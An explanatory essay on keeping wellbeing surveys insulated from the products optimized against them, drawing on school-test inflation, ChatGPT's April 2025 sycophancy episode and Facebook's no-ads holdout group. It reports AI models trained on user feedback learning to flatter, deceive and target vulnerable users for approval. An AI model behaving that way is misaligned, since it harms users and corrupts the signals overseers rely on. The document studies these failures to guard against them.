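# Insulating wellbeing measurement from the system being optimized

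## What it means to insulate a wellbeing measure

A wellbeing measure is insulated when the product under study can't be trained on it and doesn't control when the questions are asked, how they are worded or how they are presented. A company needs such a measure when it asks users how satisfied, supported or happy they feel and then changes the product to raise their answers. A thumbs-up button, a star rating or a short survey becomes an optimized measure once the company trains the product on it or uses it to choose between versions. The score can then go up without anyone's life getting better, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether this has happened. A second measurement, taken where the product has less influence, can be used to check the first.

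One of the two main ways companies optimize for user reports is to feed ratings directly into an AI model's training: reinforcement learning makes responses like those that earned good ratings more likely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models this way with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for approval. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to single them out and behaved properly towards everyone else. Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real customers. But such narrow targeting matters for survey design, because if a product lowers the wellbeing of 2 percent of its users by half a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of answers between people), the average across all users falls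 by only 0.01 SD, which hardly any survey could detect.

The other way is selection. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keeps the one with the better ratings. Over hundreds of tests, the product drifts towards whatever users rate highly, even if nothing in the product learns. Chance can also make a version look better than it is. Suppose a company tries twenty versions, none of which helps anybody, and measures each with a typical random error of 0.02 SD. The best of the twenty will, on average, appear to raise wellbeing by about 0.037 SD, and the company will ship it and announce an improvement in good faith.

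The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." Ratings may track wellbeing fairly well until a company tries to raise them. The company then rewards every way of raising a rating, and only some of those ways make people better off.

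Starting from a respected questionnaire is not enough to insulate a wellbeing measure. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) argues that showing an American school test is accurate when little depends on the result does not justify using it to hold schools accountable. The same caution should apply to a life-satisfaction scale that psychologists checked on volunteers with nothing at stake. Even if the scale was accurate for those volunteers, a company that turns it into a target cannot assume it will stay accurate.

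### Three routes from the product to the answer

In the feedback route, answers go back into training or into the choice between versions. This reinforces whatever raised the answers, whether that was help or flattery.

A product can also influence the answer through when the question appears, where it sits on the screen and how it is worded, which may be called the presentation route. An app that asks "How are you feeling?" just after a pleasant conversation, and never after someone has closed it in frustration, will collect happier answers from the same people and none from people who have quit. A team may well introduce this bias by accident if it tests different moments for the prompt and keeps the one with the best response rate.

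In the respondent route, a product affects the measure by influencing the person who answers. Some of this influence is intended, since people who are better off should give higher ratings. It becomes a problem when the product changes how people answer without changing how well they are doing. A user may grow fond of the product, expect less from friends, or change their idea of what feeling "supported" means. Ratings of a chatbot and scores on health scales can then diverge, as they did in a month-long trial of a relationship-seeking chatbot.

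### Four designs

Two of the designs, the held-out user sample and the holdout group, are easy to confuse because their names are similar. People in a held-out user sample receive the product like everyone else, but the company never uses their answers to train it or to choose between versions. For a holdout group, the company picks people at random and withholds a change to the product from them for months or years, but it can use their answers however it likes.

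The held-out user sample is meant to block the feedback route. It follows machine learning practice, where engineers keep back some examples for testing because a model scored on its own training examples looks better than it is. Unlike test examples, however, people respond to flattery. A model that has learned from a million other users that flattery pleases will flatter the held-out users too, and they will probably be just as pleased.

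A holdout group is meant to address the respondent route by supplying people whom the change has not altered. Choosing the holdouts at random makes them similar, on average, to the people who will get the change, so a later difference between the groups comes from the change or from chance, not from the season or the news. But the people who got the change have lived with it, and their answers still reflect whatever it has done to them. A holdout group also doesn't block the feedback route by itself. If a company decides what to launch based on the difference between the groups, that difference becomes an optimized measure like any other.

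In a delayed follow-up, researchers survey people days, weeks or months after the use being studied. The product then no longer controls when people are asked, which is part of the presentation route, and any short-lived good mood has time to fade. A third-party survey removes more of the presentation route because an outside body, rather than the company, chooses the wording, the setting and the respondents. It can also block the feedback route, provided that the outside body does not give the company answers to use in training or selection. Neither design does much about lasting changes in the respondent, such as those from a year of using a companion app, which still affect the answers given to an outside interviewer.

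Researchers can combine the designs. For instance, an outside institute could survey users and a randomized holdout group six weeks after a change, and keep the individual answers to itself.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Comparing two measures requires a common scale, since a thumbs-up is yes or no while a life-satisfaction question may run from 0 to 10. Researchers usually divide the change in the average by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers. School testing uses the same convention. For comparison, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports that third graders in small classes in Tennessee read better than those in large classes by about 0.25 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.05 SD moves a person from the middle of the distribution to the 52nd percentile, and a gain of 0.30 SD moves them to the 62nd.

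Let M be the gain on the optimized measure, I the gain on the insulated one and T the gain in real wellbeing, all in SD. Then:

Goodhart gap = M − T

Share of the gap removed = (M − I) / (M − T)

Suppose ratings rise by 0.30 SD, an insulated survey shows a rise of 0.10 SD, and people's actual wellbeing rises by 0.05 SD. The Goodhart gap is 0.25 SD. Using the insulated survey instead of the ratings removes 0.20 SD, or 80 percent, of that gap. The insulated survey still overstates the improvement by 0.05 SD.

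A study can report M and I, and therefore M − I, which is 0.20 in this example, but nobody observes T, the real effect on wellbeing. Calculating the share of the bias that the design removed requires assuming a value for T, and the result varies widely with that assumption. With M at 0.30 and I at 0.10, the design has removed all of the bias if T is 0.10, 67 percent if T is zero, and 50 percent if the product has made people worse off by 0.10 SD. If T is 0.20, the formula gives 200 percent, which means that the insulated survey has overcorrected and now understates a real benefit. The data are the same in all four cases, so a company that advertises a survey as having removed 80 percent of the bias has assumed a value for the effect it set out to measure.

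M − I can also be misleading when one measure is noisier than the other. Random error widens the spread of answers, which makes the same real change look smaller in SD. On a scale where half the variance is noise, a true gain of 0.30 SD is measured as 0.21 SD. If the ratings were precise and the insulated survey was that noisy, a study would report a gap of 0.09 SD that did not exist. Statisticians can correct for this when they know how reliable each measure is. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) does so for American state tests.

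### Kentucky's two tests

There are decades of data on this kind of gap in school testing. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), as part of a reform that included cash incentives, according to the Hoover Institution. Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carried no rewards. NAEP resembles a third-party survey in several ways. Outsiders select the schools, the people who give the test have no stake in the result, and no pupil or school receives a score. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could complete in a sitting.

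In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how far the large gains on KIRIS reflected real learning. Lee, McIntire and Coladarci made a separate calculation for mathematics in *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI States* (2004), comparing the share of pupils each test rated proficient. They expressed the gains in Cohen's h, a unit for changes in percentages that can be read roughly like a standard deviation.

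| Kentucky mathematics | Proficient in 1992 | Proficient in 1996 | Gain (Cohen's h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, state test | 5% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Grade 4, NAEP | 13% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Grade 8, state test | 13% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Grade 8, NAEP | 14% | 16% | 0.06 |

The gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on NAEP in grade 4 and about six times as large in grade 8. These ratios are fragile because neither NAEP gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a small error in either gain would change its ratio a lot. The differences between the state and NAEP gains, 0.24 and 0.32, are more stable, and they are the M − I of the formula. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on NAEP between 1992 and 1994, so a ratio of those changes would make no sense.

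In a separate piece for Education Week (2008), Koretz explains that a test works like a poll, sampling a little of what pupils should know to represent the rest. This does no great harm when the stakes are low, but high stakes give teachers reason to concentrate on the sampled part and neglect the rest, and scores rise even if every question on the test is good. Wellbeing surveys have the same weakness, since five or six questions have to represent a whole life. A product tuned on "I felt listened to today" could raise that answer without changing people's sleep, work or friendships.

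Kentucky teachers' views lend this account some support. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Phelps disagrees in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, finding the evidence against high stakes thin and blaming lax test security for inflated scores. NAEP had both low stakes and disinterested administrators, so a comparison with NAEP can't by itself show which mattered more. If Phelps is right, a company would do more good by changing who runs its survey than by removing the rewards tied to it.

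It is uncertain how much of the Kentucky gap was inflation, because NAEP is an imperfect measure of true achievement. Changes in the tests are one reason for doubt. KIRIS dropped its multiple-choice questions after the early years, which makes its early and late scores harder to compare. In Maine, the other state that Lee and colleagues studied, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 60 points between 1992 and 1996, about thirteen times the NAEP gain in SD terms, but 45 of those points came in the year after the state changed its test format. Much of a gap like that may come from the test itself, and little of it from teaching.

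The two tests also cover somewhat different material. If Kentucky's pupils really improved at things in the state curriculum that NAEP barely tested, then I was lower than T, and M − I overstates the inflation. Klein and colleagues quote the testing scholar Robert Linn as saying that a divergence does not prove NAEP right but does raise questions about how far the state's gains generalize.

A more obvious worry is that pupils don't try on a test that doesn't count. Kiplinger and Linn (1993), in *Raising the stakes of test administration*, compared NAEP's usual conditions with higher-stakes ones and concluded that higher stakes would not raise scores substantially. Klein and colleagues add that if effort is equally low every year, it lowers the scores but doesn't affect the gains. That seems a good answer for school tests, but it would be a weaker one for a wellbeing survey whose respondents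 get more tired of it each time.

Who takes the test also matters. Kentucky's 1998 NAEP reading gains came into question because schools had excluded so many pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a federally funded researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first announced. The state's own test thus helped to support the independent test's result. NAEP is not wholly free of pressure either. Ho and Polikoff call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", since politicians and newspapers read its results too.

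Kentucky does not look like an isolated case. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation relative to NAEP in several states with quite different testing systems. In Texas, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the group of pupils, but by 0.13 to 0.15 SD on NAEP. In mathematics, a good part of the Texas gains on the state test also appeared on NAEP, an independent test. Fourth graders there gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the country as a whole, though the state test showed larger gains.

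The most recent estimate of the gap, by reardon and colleagues, is smaller. They find that across the states from 2009 to 2024, state tests overstated NAEP trends by about 0.05 SD every two years. They also measure NAEP's chief weakness, noise. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, and its two-year trends have a reliability of only 0.49, meaning that about half the variation between states' observed trends is error. State tests reach nearly every pupil, so a state-test trend, adjusted for its known bias and imprecision, can sometimes be a better guide to the true NAEP trend than the NAEP result.

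A company with millions of ratings and a few thousand insulated answers is in much the same position. Discarding the ratings would be a mistake, and the company might do better to use the insulated answers to estimate how inflated the ratings are. This works only while the bias stays stable, and there is little reason to expect that when the product is constantly retrained.

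## Held-out users and ChatGPT's April 2025 update

ChatGPT is a product of that kind. GPT-4o was its default model in early 2025, and OpenAI released five major updates to the model in the year after its launch. The April 2025 update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though users who tried it before its release had liked it. Those users were new to the updated version, and their ratings of it can't have been in its training data, because OpenAI gathered that data before the version existed. Yet they did not warn OpenAI that the model was too flattering.

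### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI gave a fuller account a week after the launch, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them whether or not they are right. To update the model, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its responses. In April the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

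OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that teams inside the company similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

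The investigation also describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users in an A/B test. Users preferred the responses from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Thumbs ratings are among the metrics OpenAI uses in such tests, so the training and the launch test rewarded some of the same reactions.

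Offline evaluations, in which the company runs a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good too. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI says that some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate people and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company knew of a specific concern. Either way, it gave the good test results more weight than the experts' doubts.

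The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Vocal users immediately complained about absurd praise. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Neither account gives average ratings from after the launch, so the typical user may have still liked HH.

The restored version, called GG, also had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. An A/B test only compares a new version with the one it would replace, so flattery that both versions share does not show up in the result.

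### Benefit, shared bias and luck

The gain that a company measures for its chosen version has three parts:

M = T + B + E

T is still the real gain in wellbeing. B is shared bias, which raises ratings from users in general, including held-out users, without raising their wellbeing. E is selection noise, the luck that helped this version beat the others. The Goodhart gap, M − T, is therefore B + E.

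Selection noise is a form of the winner's curse. In an auction where nobody knows what the item is worth, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most. Similarly, a company that picks the version with the top score tends to pick one whose random error was large and positive. In the earlier example of twenty useless versions, the winner's score of 0.037 SD was all luck. The standard error (the typical random error) was 0.02 SD, and the highest of twenty draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the middle. If the company now shows the winner to fresh users, their random errors are independent of the errors that made it win, so its expected score is its true effect, zero.

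Suppose instead that all twenty versions flatter people, which raises ratings by 0.10 SD but does not affect wellbeing. The winner should score about 0.137 SD in the first test and 0.10 SD with fresh users. Retesting with fresh users therefore removes 27 percent of the gap between the gain in ratings and the gain in wellbeing.

In practice, some versions will flatter more than others, so the company will select for flattery as well as luck. The last row of the table assumes that the effect of flattery on ratings varies between versions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 SD.

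| Twenty versions, no real benefit | Winner's score, first test | Winner's score, fresh users | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 0.037 SD | 0 | 100% |
| All flatter equally | 0.137 SD | 0.10 SD | 27% |
| Flattery varies | 0.101 SD | 0.087 SD | 14% |

A larger test reduces the noise but not the bias, so testing on fresh users would remove even less error. With a very large comparison group, a standard error of 0.02 SD takes about 2,500 users per version, and 0.002 SD takes 250,000. With 250,000, the best of five useless versions would look better than it is by only about 0.002 SD. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, so 250,000 people would have been one user in 2,000. A company of that size can make selection noise small by running larger tests, and most of the remaining error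 is likely to be shared bias.

The A/B testers were not strictly a held-out user sample, because OpenAI used their reactions to choose HH. A strict design would have asked a second group to rate HH after it had won, which would have removed E but not changed B. Some of HH's advantage may also have been real, since the update included changes unrelated to flattery. OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B result, so outsiders can't work out how much of the advantage was real and how much came from E or B.

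### What people approve of at the time

The 0.10 SD in the example is invented, but there is good evidence of shared bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic AI responses in two studies, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in quality and their own likelihood of using the model again 13 percent higher. The sycophantic responses also made participants less willing to repair their relationships after a conflict. Selection noise can't explain the higher ratings, because nobody had picked the sycophantic model for scoring well with these participants.

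People also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

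*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million everyday conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for "disempowerment potential". This means that the exchange could lead a user to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

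The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The share was also above average when the transcript contained signs that a user had come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words, or adopted its judgments, in ways that did not fit their own values. The researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. Still, the contrast suggests that a thumbs-down can reflect harm the user has noticed, and that users who have been misled will often rate the conversation favorably.

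These data have weaknesses, since people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern across subject areas, which suggests that it isn't just due to people giving more generous ratings when they talk about personal matters.

Even if people approve of flattery, a model trained on their preferences does not necessarily become more flattering. Companies often train on the scores of a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little as the number of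 answers to choose from grew. This fits OpenAI's explanation that another reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the April changes weakened that signal.

There is also some evidence that the bias levels off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used written instructions to give one OpenAI model several personas, then tested how often each answered factual questions accurately while a user pushed back. The persona told to put accuracy first was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic persona 8.7 percent. In two studies with about 200 people each, one on policy discussions and one on email writing, participants found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. The emails written with its help were no better or worse. But participants did not rate the sycophantic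 personas higher than the ordinary model. The ordinary model may already flatter people enough to get most of the available approval, or the studies may have been too small to detect a difference, since groups of 50 can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.56 SD or more.

One possible remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the answer. After the GPT-4o episode, the AI newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Another rater would be less exposed to the flattery, but couldn't report whether the user felt helped.

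### How a held-out sample wears out

Even against selection noise, a held-out sample gives full protection only the first time it is used. If a team checks its held-out users every week and drops the changes they happened to dislike, after a few months it will have fitted the product to those particular people. It will also have fitted the product to the random errors in their answers, even though it never trained on those answers.

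Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 percent accuracy. They used half the records for training and held out the other half. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in both halves, combined 500 of them into a prediction rule, and tested the rule on the held-out half, where it appeared to be right more than 63 percent of the time.

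Their solution is a "reusable holdout", an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst may ask for any average on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the mean satisfaction with a new version. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts with a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of times it may reveal something about the held-out data.
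2. For each question, it computes the average in the training data and in the held-out data, and compares the difference with the tolerance, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy tolerance, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the held-out average with more random noise added, and takes one unit off the budget.
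5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits what the analyst can learn about any individual in the held-out sample, which keeps the analyst from fitting the product to those individuals. Every answer is guaranteed, with a high probability chosen in advance, to be within a chosen error of the true population average, as long as the training data have misled the analyst on fewer questions than the budget allows.

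One drawback is lower precision. Dwork and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.04 in their experiment, and they note that the reported accuracy could be off by up to that much. An error that large would be serious for a wellbeing survey. If answers on a 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 0.04 is 0.20 SD, twice the flattery effect in the example above.

The other drawback is sample size. The formula in the paper requires about 55 million held-out users for a company to ask 100 questions with a budget of ten and have 95 percent confidence that every answer is within 0.05. Recruiting a fresh group for each question would take about 1,700 people per group, or 170,000 in all. With a budget of ten, the proven guarantee requires fewer people than fresh groups only beyond roughly 30,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct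 use, and 10,000 held-out records were enough in their experiment, but a company that relies on such results no longer has the guarantee. A later analysis, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), derives a different error bound, which can't fall below about 0.18 for a tolerance of 0.04 and 95 percent confidence.

None of this corrects for bias that the training users and held-out users share. If flattery pleases both groups equally, the two averages agree, and Thresholdout returns the inflated training average. HH would probably have passed if OpenAI had tested it this way.

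### Veto and target

A held-out sample stays reliable longer if the company uses it as a veto rather than a target. Using it as a target means launching the version with the highest held-out score. Using it as a veto means choosing a version on other grounds and launching it only if its held-out score clears a floor. In the example of twenty useless versions, the target inflates the winner's held-out score by 0.037 SD, while a veto with a floor of −0.02 SD inflates the score of the version that passes by only about 0.006 SD.

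Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, that comes close to a formal veto. It answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of failures, so there are few possible sequences of answers and the analyst can't learn much from them. If a team asks twenty questions and may fail two of them, the chance of a false alarm on the last question is at most 211 times what it would be with a fresh sample. That increase is tolerable if the chance with a fresh sample is one in 100,000.

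A veto becomes a target again if the team keeps submitting versions until one passes. With a standard error of 0.02 SD, a version that lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD has about a 7 percent chance of clearing the floor of −0.02 SD. If the team submits twenty equally harmful versions, with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 75 percent. Publishing a score can also make it a target, as happened to private ratings on a freelance marketplace.

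A veto based on user ratings fails against flattery even on the first try. If the harmful version also raises ratings by 0.10 SD through flattery, its expected score is +0.05 SD and it will pass nearly every time. A useful veto needs a measure that flattery does not raise, and in April 2025 the expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to one. After the episode, OpenAI promised to block launches when qualitative signals showed problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. The volunteer trial seems the weakest of these measures because volunteers can enjoy flattery too.

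By August 2025 OpenAI was scoring responses for sycophancy and also using the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On the offline test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in live conversations as well as on fixed prompts. But OpenAI does not explain whether it used the same scoring method for both the reward and the tests. If it did, the figures may overstate the improvement, because training would also have reinforced any kind of flattery the scorer missed.

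OpenAI still uses user reactions in its decisions. The part of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers a question learns partly from users' preferences and from when they switch models. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also said it still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a staff memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

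Some of OpenAI's newer checks do not depend on users' approval. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, OpenAI took past conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label safety problems in the results. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built tests for disallowed content around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and said it would keep monitoring after launch. Such checks could serve as vetoes that flattery would not affect, though they assess what the model writes and not how users are doing afterwards.

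Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that AI companies survey consenting users days or weeks after a conversation, at first only to evaluate the model and then, once researchers have validated the answers, to train it. They also want companies to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. A company that does both will need to keep some of its follow-up respondents out of training permanently, because delayed answers also become an optimized measure once the company trains on them.

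## Facebook's no-ads holdout group

Everyone in a held-out user sample has the product, so their answers can't show how they would be doing without it. A holdout group provides that comparison. Facebook has kept one since 2013, made up of a random 0.5 percent of users who see no ads in their newsfeed, the stream of posts that appears when they open the app. Facebook assigns people to a group when they join, using a random-looking code generated from their user ID. They stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook, and the company doesn't tell them about it.

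In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to find out whether ads make Facebook worth less to the people who see them. In March and April 2022, nearly nine years after the experiment began, they surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. The study's registry entry, *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), lists 39,647 people with ads and 13,436 without.

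### Putting a price on a month without Facebook

The survey did not mention ads. It offered people money to stop using Facebook for a month:

1. An invitation appeared at the top of the newsfeed. People who accepted it first said whether they would consider giving up Facebook for money. Those who said no, and then declined to hear more, went no further.
2. Everyone else who agreed to the terms received a first offer, picked at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, and accepted or rejected it.
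3. Meta, Facebook's parent company, emailed a small random sample of those who had accepted and made them the offer for real. It paid the ones who kept their account deactivated for a month.
4. The researchers used the share of people who rejected each amount to estimate the offer that half would reject.

People have a reason to answer honestly because they might be paid real money. Someone who would need $35 to leave does best by accepting $50 and rejecting $20. Holding out for more can't raise the offer because the amount is already fixed.

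For the last step, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers in each group:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(offer)

P is the probability that a person rejects the offer, and b is negative because people reject large offers less often. P is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the median valuation is exp(−a / b). Economists call this amount the willingness to accept. After the first offer, the survey made people a second, unannounced one. The researchers had planned to use those answers too, but dropped them because they seemed to depend on the amount of the first offer. Including them would not have changed the main finding.

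### The result and two ways to read it

The median valuation was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $3.06 lower with ads to $1.25 higher. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18, about 10 percent of the median valuation. Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give results for smaller groups in a slide presentation with the same title.

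| Median valuation per month | No ads | Ads | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | $31.95 | $31.04 | −$0.90 (−3.06 to 1.25) |
| Least time on Facebook | $20.96 | $19.86 | −$1.10 (−4.10 to 1.91) |
| Middle third by time | $34.78 | $34.40 | −$0.38 (−4.66 to 3.90) |
| Most time on Facebook | $40.47 | $40.75 | $0.28 (−4.10 to 4.67) |
| Newest members | $23.92 | $21.64 | −$2.29 (−5.25 to 0.68) |
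| Middle third by membership | $32.78 | $30.71 | −$2.08 (−6.16 to 2.01) |
| Longest-standing members | $44.65 | $46.29 | $1.64 (−4.04 to 7.31) |
| United States | $52.90 | $48.53 | −$4.38 (−12.82 to 4.07) |
| Seven other European countries | $32.95 | $32.23 | −$0.73 (−4.06 to 2.60) |
| Britain | $33.57 | $32.98 | −$0.59 (−4.85 to 3.66) |
| Mexico | $14.95 | $15.10 | $0.15 (−2.26 to 2.57) |

None of these differences is significant either, but some of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large loss of value. In the United States, the data are compatible with ads having removed almost a quarter of Facebook's value. In the comparison by time, the "most time" third also may not contain the same sort of people in both groups, because people with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook.

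The study can't rule out that ads reduced the value people got from Facebook by the same percentage as the time they spent on it. A 9.4 percent fall in value would have been about $3.00, which is just inside the confidence interval.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for the null result. Ads may do users very little harm, or they may annoy users about as much as they help them find things they want. The experiment can't separate the two, because it only compares ordinary ads with almost none.

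A smaller experiment, run outside Meta, gives some support to the second explanation. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid most ads, cutting the number they saw by 82 percent, and their active time rose by 6 percent. For others, it replaced ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else, and their active time fell by 13 percent in the long run. People evidently react to the ads they see. The fall may mean that they get some value from well-chosen ads, or just that badly chosen ones are more annoying.

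Neither change affected how much people wanted to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. This only weakly confirms the larger study, because the comparison for hidden ads had only about 400 people in each group and could easily have missed a difference of a few dollars. The researchers also recruited through Facebook ads, which people who hate ads are less likely to click.

### A price is not a wellbeing score

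Willingness to accept measures how much people want to keep something, and people can want to keep things that don't make them happy. Someone may demand $100 to leave Facebook because their friends arrange their social lives there, even if scrolling through it makes them miserable. The amount also depends on how much money people have. The median American wanted more than three times as much as the median Mexican, but it would be odd to infer that Facebook does three times as much for American wellbeing. And a user who bought something useless because of an ad might value Facebook just as highly as before.

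People also didn't always do what they had said they would. Of the 381 people Meta emailed after they accepted an offer, 170 took it up and 113 completed the month. Some of the rest may have missed the email, and others may have underestimated how much they would want to stay on Facebook. If people did underestimate this, the medians are too low, but the comparison is affected only if it was more common in one group.

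The holdout group still saw a few ads, because the experiment does not cover every part of Facebook. In the 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention video ads and display ads on the website. Seeing these ads would make any effect of ads look slightly smaller than it is.

A more serious reason for caution is that Meta has an interest in the answer. Five of the seven authors worked there during the research, and a Meta employee led the analysis. The other two authors had received unrestricted gifts from the company. Random assignment in 2013 left little room to rig the groups, and the main result is a simple comparison of two medians. But the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how the choice of sample, weights or model affected the result.

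### The people who had already left

Only people who still used Facebook could answer the survey. If ads had driven away the people who disliked them most, the remaining users would look more content than the full group Facebook had assigned to see ads.

Suppose a company gives a new version of an app to 1,000 people and withholds it from another 1,000. Without the change, 200 people in each group would score 4 out of 10 for wellbeing and 800 would score 7. The new version lowers the score of everyone who gets it by 0.3. Some of the unhappiest users then quit, and quitting doesn't affect their wellbeing.

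| Group | People still there to survey | Average score | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | 1,000 | 6.40 | |
| New version, nobody quits | 1,000 | 6.10 | −0.30 |
| New version, 100 unhappy users quit | 900 | 6.37 | −0.03 |
| New version, 150 unhappy users quit | 850 | 6.52 | +0.12 |

If 100 people quit, the survey misses nine tenths of the harm, and if 150 quit, the harmful version appears to be good for people. Surveying more of the remaining users would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

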